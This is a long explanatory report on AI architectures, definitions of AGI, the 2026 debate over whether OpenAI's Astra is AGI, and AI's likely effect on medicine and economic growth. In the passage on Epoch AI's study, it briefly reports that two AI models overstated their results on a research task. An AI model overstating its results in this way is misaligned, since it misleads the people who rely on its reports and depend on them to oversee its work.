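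State-space models need less memory for long inputs. A transformer reading a million tokens stores keys and values for all of them at every layer, while a state-space model's summary stays the same size. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every entry in a phone book, so these models are worse at looking up an exact detail from far back. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, which recast cup-swapping as chess moves, also proved that models like Mamba are confined to TC⁰, the same theoretical limit that applies to a transformer's forward pass.

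Hybrids keep a few attention layers for exact lookups. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, uses attention in one of every eight layers, so it stores about an eighth as many keys and values as a similar transformer with the same number of layers. Nvidia and Alibaba have since released capable hybrids.

A text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. It predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats. A 1,000-token answer might take 50 passes instead of the 1,000 needed to generate one token at a time. Gemini Diffusion, which Google previewed in 2025, generated over 1,000 tokens a second and roughly matched a small Gemini model on coding, but did clearly worse on difficult science questions.

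As far as outsiders can tell, no pure state-space or text diffusion model has matched the best transformers across a broad range of tasks. Hybrids have come closer, but they are harder to judge because the leading companies don't publish their designs, and some of their models may already be hybrids. The main benefits so far have been greater speed and lower memory use. Handling long contexts more efficiently would help an agent that has to remember a week's work, but it doesn't add a kind of reasoning that transformers lack.

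### Networks with explicit rules

Gary Marcus thinks AI needs a larger change, to hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences with attention is only one of the things it does.

He has worried since the 1990s that networks often fail outside the range of their training. Suppose a small network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. The last digit is always 0, so the network never learns what to do when it is 1, and it may well fail on every odd number. A program with the rule "output equals input" works for all binary numbers.

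Marcus's favourite example of good AI is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It is highly specialised, but its network relies heavily on attention, so it supports the case for specialisation more than the case against transformers. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, fits his argument better. Its language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them by strict rules.

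Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, extend this to other subjects. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people had already built rigorous abstractions. They propose building similar abstractions for other fields, such as graphs of medical facts and how they relate, then using them to generate training exercises for small specialist models. Another model would divide up each question, perhaps sending the chemistry of a new drug to one specialist and the legal issues to another.

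A competing explanation for why models are good at mathematics and code is that software can check the answers, so developers can reward correct ones millions of times. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a field with well-organised concepts but no easy way to check conclusions. If models trained on its concepts improved greatly, Belova and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

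The obvious reply to Marcus is that language models already combine neural networks with symbolic programs. When a model writes a Python program and runs it, the network determines what to calculate and the program applies exact rules to variables. A model asked to copy odd numbers can write a one-line program to do it. In a more impressive case, Astra wrote small programs in ARC-AGI-3 to predict where guards would move, which amounts to building a simple world model of the game. Marcus can fairly treat this as support for his view, and he credits tools with much of the recent progress.

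The remaining disagreement is about the steps that no program checks. Suppose a model has to work out the penalty for a late delivery under a contract. Python will correctly calculate 2% a week for three weeks, but the network first has to judge whether a port strike excuses the delay. If it gets that wrong, the penalty will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Advocates of hybrids want rules to govern more of that judgment, while the AI companies are mostly relying on better training to improve it. The companies' approach has worked so far wherever training could reward correct answers, but it is much less proven elsewhere.

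Goertzel objects to putting so much of the field's money and talent into one design. His own project, Hyperon, connects neural networks, logical reasoning and evolving programs through a shared store of knowledge, the common framework he and Pennachin called for in 2007. Hyperon has not produced anything comparable to the leading language models, though it has had a tiny fraction of their funding. His objection doesn't depend on Hyperon succeeding. If there is even a modest chance that progress in language models will stall, it makes sense to keep working on some alternatives, because a neglected approach could take years to revive.

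### Replacing the goal

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv go further and would replace AGI as the field's aim. Their February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defines superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks they can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns.

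Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen is by most accounts the best chess player in history, yet an ordinary program beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of this argument that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

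Both sides have a point, but the dispute is largely about the word "general". Morris's and Hendrycks's groups used human breadth as the standard, not the ability to solve every possible problem. A system can meet that standard whether or not human breadth deserves to be called general.

The other main argument is that specialists beat generalists when resources are limited. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. Specializing in this way is sensible engineering, but a general system could use AlphaFold for the protein, as a biologist does. The researchers also accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share a structure, which is a large part of why language models became so useful.

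SAI is also harder to measure than it appears. Suppose one system takes ten hours to master each of a thousand jobs, and another masters a single job in a minute. Speed alone favours the second, so a fair score has to include the range of tasks, which someone must choose. Goldfeder and colleagues limit them to tasks with "utility" but do not define the term. A system that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would also satisfy most definitions of AGI once it had done the learning. SAI therefore keeps nearly all of AGI's breadth, and its main contribution is to put learning ahead of existing skill, as Chollet had already done.

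The proposal leaves the choice of architecture open. Goldfeder and colleagues favour world models and repeat LeCun's argument about compounding errors, but they reject the idea that any single design should dominate.

### What researchers expect from scaling

Many researchers shared these doubts about the industry's approach. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

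The survey question was about scaling, though people often cite the result as a verdict against transformers. Someone who expected AGI to come from a transformer with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely". The phrase "current AI approaches" is also dated. Reasoning models were only months old when the report came out, and respondents may have disagreed about whether training them counted as scaling or as something new. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more recent, but its AGI forecasts are about dates, so they don't show whether researchers have changed their minds about the method.

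## Whether AGI arrived in 2026

OpenAI's leaders don't share the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. In April 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about text models was over and that they would lead to AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, he said he thought they had led to AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

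At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's launch materials made no such claim, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

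Brockman gave no definition at the launch. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used the standard of "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to OpenAI's charter, but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. He had come closer to a definition in the spring. R&D World reported that he told an interviewer AGI would still be uneven but would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and that he was "70 to 80% there". If he was still using that standard at the launch, Astra closed the remaining gap in about five months.

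He also told Stratechery that it is a detail whether the system is a transformer, or whether its memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad. He cares that it can learn from its user and adapt. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's architecture, so even someone who accepts his claim can't be certain that a transformer reached AGI. The most likely design is a transformer, perhaps with some other layers mixed in.

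On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without qualification and credited the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. He didn't define the term either. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. His financial interest is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word, though it doesn't make him wrong. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

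Huang had already announced AGI in March, under a much easier test. Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang answered "I think it's now" and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Huang also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. An app that briefly went viral would pass this test, so the March claim could be true even if AI couldn't do most of a chief executive's job.

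### The case that AGI is here

The most careful argument that AGI has arrived predates Astra. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that AGI had arrived with language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains the ability to do much else.

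People are a poor model for general intelligence based on language, because someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. This is a strong case that language models are general, but it doesn't establish how well a system must perform to count as AGI. Anyone who accepts it also has to date AGI to about 2023, so Astra's release would not mark its arrival.

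Chen and colleagues went further in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, claiming that AI already has human-level intelligence and citing a "cascade of evidence" about what language models can do. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in Briggs's *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, calls this a stale appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. That distinction doesn't matter for most definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues, for example, consider only what a system can do, and a system that perfectly simulated a competent accountant could do the same work.

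Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more damaging objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that the *Nature* comment could declare success only by redefining it as good results on particular tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's work as the older standard. But Legg and Hutter's formula also measures only how well an agent performs, so it does not support a contrast between performance and "real" intelligence. It does support a complaint about the choice of tasks, since nobody can estimate performance across every possible environment from a few well-known tests that developers train for. Astra's later success on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 answers part of that complaint.

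AI's new mathematics is harder to dismiss, because the training data can't have contained proofs that nobody had found. Within about a week of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society, an unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Every step in a formal proof follows from fixed rules, so a program can check it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is far less work than refereeing a long proof.

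Astra also solved ten open problems that OpenAI had set it, with proofs in the formal language Lean, and Fried mentions that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, followed in November. That proof was also found with AI, and how much it adds to the case for AGI depends on how much the AI found without help.

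These results make it very hard to maintain that language models only imitate what they have read, but they are weaker evidence of generality. Mathematics is the field where software can most easily check a model's work, and a system could in principle settle famous conjectures while being unable to manage a small office. AGI Society adds that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra, so the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't directly support what Brockman and Huang said about Astra. Someone using OpenAI's charter could still count the proof, since the charter defines AGI as "systems", plural.

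### The case against

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use so much computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and trained on far less text, yet would learn and reason better. That standard is well beyond human level, but his objection about data still applies at human level, because language models are trained on vastly more words than a child hears.

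Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. But a system that can do whatever an experienced AI researcher asks, as well as the researcher and faster, would be fairly close to human-level AI in AI research. His objection is strongest if AGI requires original ideas, though most people seldom have those at work either.

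Epoch AI, a research group, tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models would have reached 53 and 50.4. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models got further without matching the method, but they already had information about it, so their results aren't directly comparable.

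This is only one task, and it compared the models with specialists who had succeeded at it. Nearly all adults would have recovered none of the gain. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI had become a top AI researcher by then, but much weaker evidence against AGI in the sense of an ordinary person's range of abilities. It also contrasts sharply with the mathematics, where ideas are much easier to check.

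The most specific standard comes from a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks, and said that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; do much the same with a new novel; write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
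| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

Ten separate systems wouldn't count, though some tailoring is allowed, perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. A panel of judges will decide. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, will pay $20,000 if AI falls short, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it succeeds. Purely as a gamble, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident that AI will succeed.

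At Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the bet's ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). He may have softened within days, since *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an automated news summary from 0dev, reports that he credited Astra with one or two. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the video game task, at least for simple turn-based games, and the formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence for the last task. Neither is conclusive, because the bet requires success on "almost any" game and on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

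A system that failed at Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries could pass at most seven tasks, too few for Brundage to win the bet. A system must manage at least one of the three for him to win, and hardly any human could do that. So failing the bet is weak evidence that a system isn't AGI, although failing the four tasks meant for ordinary adults would be strong evidence.

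Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write Hendrycks's definition and then "shifted the debate" to the bet. But the bet predates that definition by about ten months, and it is easier than Marcus's earlier lists in one respect, since he and Brundage removed the physical tasks. Forrester is more convincing in saying that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

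### The definitions applied

AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models even for the Turing test. Some of its figures are already old. It gave Astra 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November. The table below instead applies the definitions from the earlier sections to the best systems of December 2026, including their tools.

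| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: abilities beyond direct training | Met | Language models had them by 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, level 1 (Emerging) | Met | Morris and colleagues gave this rating in 2023 |
| Levels of AGI, level 2 (Competent) | Untested | The framework has no list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | Untested | GPT-5's 57% is the latest score |
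| Burnell and colleagues: above the median on ten faculties | Untested | Nobody has published a profile |
| Chollet: no tasks left that are easy for people and hard for AI | Untested | ARC-AGI-3 no longer qualifies, but other such tasks may |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023: able to earn about $100 billion | Untested | The companies ended the clause first |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Untested | The Atari game was still outstanding in February |
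| Metaculus, general | Not met | It includes assembling a model car |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not met | AI is uneven at office work and much weaker at physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not met | It requires top professional work in every office occupation |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | Not met | Both include physical work |
| Gubrud: any phase of industrial or military operations | Not met | Mines, factories and armies still need people |
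| US–China commission: beats the sharpest minds at every task | Not met | Experts still lead in many fields |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Not met | The group that defined it expects it in 2027 |
| Transformative AI | Not met | No change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten | Not met | It requires work at prize-winning level |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: can learn to beat people at any human task | Not met | Learning on the job is still weak |

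Current models clearly meet only the two lowest standards. Researchers developed the definitions based on human abilities to settle whether AGI has arrived, but they have mostly not tested current models against them, so the September debate lacked the most useful evidence. Hendrycks's group could supply some of it by scoring the leading models again.

Whether AGI arrived in 2026 is less clear under OpenAI's own definition than under the others. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't measure what share of the economy's work Astra can do, or how well people would do on the same tasks. Todd suggests a more practical reading of the definition, that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. He judged in the spring that AI clearly didn't meet that standard, and physical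 work alone keeps it a long way off.

Some of the gaps that Todd listed in the spring have narrowed since. He named simple web navigation, projects lasting more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat the system, and learning from experience for longer than about a week. Computer use has improved most visibly. On the OSWorld 2.0 test, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. The experiments on agents' memory give much less reason to think that the gap in learning from experience has closed.

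Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chollet's criterion for AGI is much the same. Walsh's prediction will become less credible with each month that nobody finds such a task.

### Why the disagreement grew

As AI systems improved, people disagreed more about whether they were AGI, because they set the threshold for it at different levels of ability. Suppose five people place AGI at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a single scale of ability. When the best system is at 10, they all say it isn't AGI. When it reaches 50, two say yes and three say no, so six of the ten possible pairs disagree. At 110 they all agree again. On this model, we should expect disagreement on the way to AGI, and further progress will end it.

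The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in an interview with TRT World around late 2024. He said that differences between definitions hardly mattered while AGI was far away, but that they start to matter as it gets closer. He joked that in practice AGI might be whatever level of intelligence led OpenAI to cut its obligations to Microsoft. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer gives AGI that role, so Brockman could speak freely in September without starting a dispute over revenue.

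The five-person model oversimplifies by treating ability as a single scale. A system might score 150 for mathematics but 10 for remembering last month's work. People who care mainly about reasoning would call it AGI, while people who care mainly about learning would not, and further progress in mathematics wouldn't settle their disagreement. Since AI has improved very unevenly, such disagreements could last much longer than the kind Bostrom describes.

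Incentives also lead people to define AGI differently. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the line after each advance so that machines still fell short of it, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. A chip maker gains from an early announcement of AGI, while a well-known sceptic has a reputation (and in Marcus's case a bet) that depends on a late one. Todd worries that if people hear AGI is already here and daily life looks much the same, they may stop taking warnings about it seriously.

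Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI is "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She thinks Astra hasn't achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That reason would count equally against saying that Astra is *not* AGI. It also conflicts with the view of Walsh, who expects Astra to fail a standard he evidently considers clear enough to apply.

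The term "AGI" is vague rather than empty, because it has clear cases at both ends. Nearly everyone agrees that a chess program isn't AGI, and nearly everyone would agree that a machine able to do and learn everything a person can, including physical work, is. Johnson's claim that the concept has no stable content, which would mean that better systems won't produce agreement, therefore seems too strong. But the argument is persuasive about the systems of 2026. Unlike "tall", which is vague about one quantity, "AGI" is vague about several, including breadth, skill, learning and cost, and these systems are far ahead on some and far behind on others. If someone says only that they are or aren't AGI, a listener mostly learns which quantity the speaker cares about.

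## Whether AGI would solve large social problems

The leaders of AI companies justify building AGI mainly by the benefits they expect from it, such as cures for most diseases. Their critics mostly accept that a very capable system would speed up research, but doubt that a shortage of research is what keeps people ill or poor.

### The promise

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed case that AGI could solve large social problems. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment, and it runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system could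 count as AGI under many definitions and still fall well short of this.

Amodei predicts that within five to ten years of such a system's arrival, biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years' worth of normal progress. He expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and cures for most mental illness, and thinks a 95% fall in cancer is possible. He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

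The prediction about cancer goes further than the trend he cites for it. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in 148 years.

Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poorer countries, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies reached about 10%. At 20%, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level today. On climate, he expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal much cheaper.

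Sam Altman's claims are broader and less detailed. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2024), he lists "fixing the climate" among the triumphs to come. Altman (2025) imagines a world that cures all diseases, and suggests that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. He also writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else, and much of the disagreement is about the governance condition.

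### Amodei's list of limits

Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks what similarly limits the value of more intelligence. He lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
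- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects these factors to limit AI severely at first, but he expects AI to find ways around most of them over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. His critics would accept most of these factors, so they disagree with him largely about how long each limit would last.

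### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers have a formula for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If $p$ is the share of the time that the improvement affects and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the result can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, a blog post, estimates that the work before human trials takes up roughly a third of the time and cost of developing a drug. If AI made that third instant, the whole process would be only 1.5 times faster. When AI also shortens the trials, each stage's share has its own divisor. For a drug that would normally take 12 years:

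| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Trials become twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery becomes instant and trials twice as fast | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |
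| Discovery becomes instant and trials take a year | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 |

Halving the length of trials saves as much time as eliminating the discovery stage. The last row uses Amodei's estimate of about a year per drug, so his prediction depends heavily on how long trials take.

The formula gives the time one drug takes, but AI could also increase the number of drugs that succeed. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts the cost of a new drug at about $2.5 billion, including failures, and the chance that a drug entering human trials wins approval at 9% to 14%. At 10%, companies test ten drugs for each one approved. If better design raised the chance to 50%, they would test only two, and the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, although each would still take as long to develop.

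### Whether trials can go faster

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), argues that Amodei confuses these two kinds of improvement. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats are such good predictors of which drugs will work that 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, and the trials are still slow and expensive. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

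Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This is partly right, because the number of participants a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many people. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But people catch COVID within weeks, whereas dementia develops over decades, so a trial of even a perfect preventive drug for dementia can't show that it works until enough people in the untreated group have fallen ill.

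Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as denser bones instead of fewer fractures. According to Teslo, getting bone density accepted took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and opaque. She also recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves the study and researchers only notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. AI could help find early signs, but governments could adopt the Australian system now without it.

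Early results for drugs designed with AI are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety. In May 2025, the company Recursion dropped an AI-discovered drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up didn't confirm the promising early results.

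### Institutions and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point about trials to the whole economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the argument as a series of stages in which researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and a better model mainly helps with the early ones. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

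Some productivity gains may also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many pages, the lawyers are more productive, but the court is no closer to a just decision.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity rises by only 0.1% to 0.9%. The figures predate today's agents, which can do whole tasks unsupervised, so AI's share of work is probably higher now. The figures still support the distinction between access and use, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI contributes now.

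A trial in Kenya shows that AI can help clinicians make fewer errors, but that getting them to act on its warnings can be difficult. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits, some with an AI assistant that read clinicians' notes and warned them about likely mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. But clinicians ignored many of the warnings until Penda coached them to respond. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better was 3.8% with the assistant and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

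In Nigeria, secondary school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot and a teacher twice a week for six weeks. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues reported in a 2025 World Bank paper that these students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than a control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would lift an average student to about the 62nd percentile. But the control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of 12 extra sessions with a teacher.

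These results suggest that AI far short of AGI can already help poorer countries if someone supplies the devices, training and staff. They provide little evidence about how fast a much more capable system would spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. That judgment looks weaker now that METR's researchers have estimated that AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove limits outside the system, since even a brilliant chip designer has to wait for a factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide up work excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent. The AI Amodei describes is superhuman at nearly all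 office work, so that part of their case does not cover it.

### Conflicts that no calculation removes

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called many social problems "wicked". Unlike a chess problem, a problem such as urban poverty has no definite solution that anyone can check, because people disagree about what the problem is, and each description favours a different remedy. Planners also can never say that they have finished, and every attempt changes people's lives.

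In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi apply a similar argument to AI in government. An official in the 1930s had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would revive the economy. A computer can find the best plan only after somebody has decided how much each goal matters. Officials can ask a language model to balance the two, but there is no agreed way to judge the result.

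Suppose a government can build a dam in one of two places, and AI predicts the effects perfectly:

| Plan | Gain for the city | Gain for the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A, and the city pays the village 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Even perfect predictions can't determine whether A is better than B, since that depends on how much a loss to the village matters. But they do reveal a third option that both the village and the city prefer to B. AGI could find many such bargains that people now miss, so the argument about conflicting interests is too strong if it implies that calculation never helps. The village would still have to trust the city to pay after the dam was built. In some conflicts no bargain is possible, as when two groups want control of the same holy site.

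### Growth and the hardest tasks

In a 2023 essay, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang apply the bottleneck argument to economic growth. They imagine an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still need buildings. This fits the formula if writing was originally about half of the economy. Similarly, if a research project requires someone to summarise papers and then do lab work, automating the summaries leaves the lab work as the bottleneck. AI's recent proofs came from mathematics, which requires almost no lab work.

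*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy around this idea. Tasks in the model are "weak links", meaning that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. For one plausible degree of substitution, and with the inputs to each task held fixed, the model's equation becomes the bottleneck formula, where $p$ is the share of spending on the tasks that AI improves. If software is 2% of spending, an infinite supply of it makes the economy only 2% richer.

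Automation still matters in the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks people had automated in each year.

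Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to these weak links. AI company leaders expect large effects within decades or even years, whereas in the cautious version of the model, output is only 4% higher by 2040. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, supports caution by noting that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

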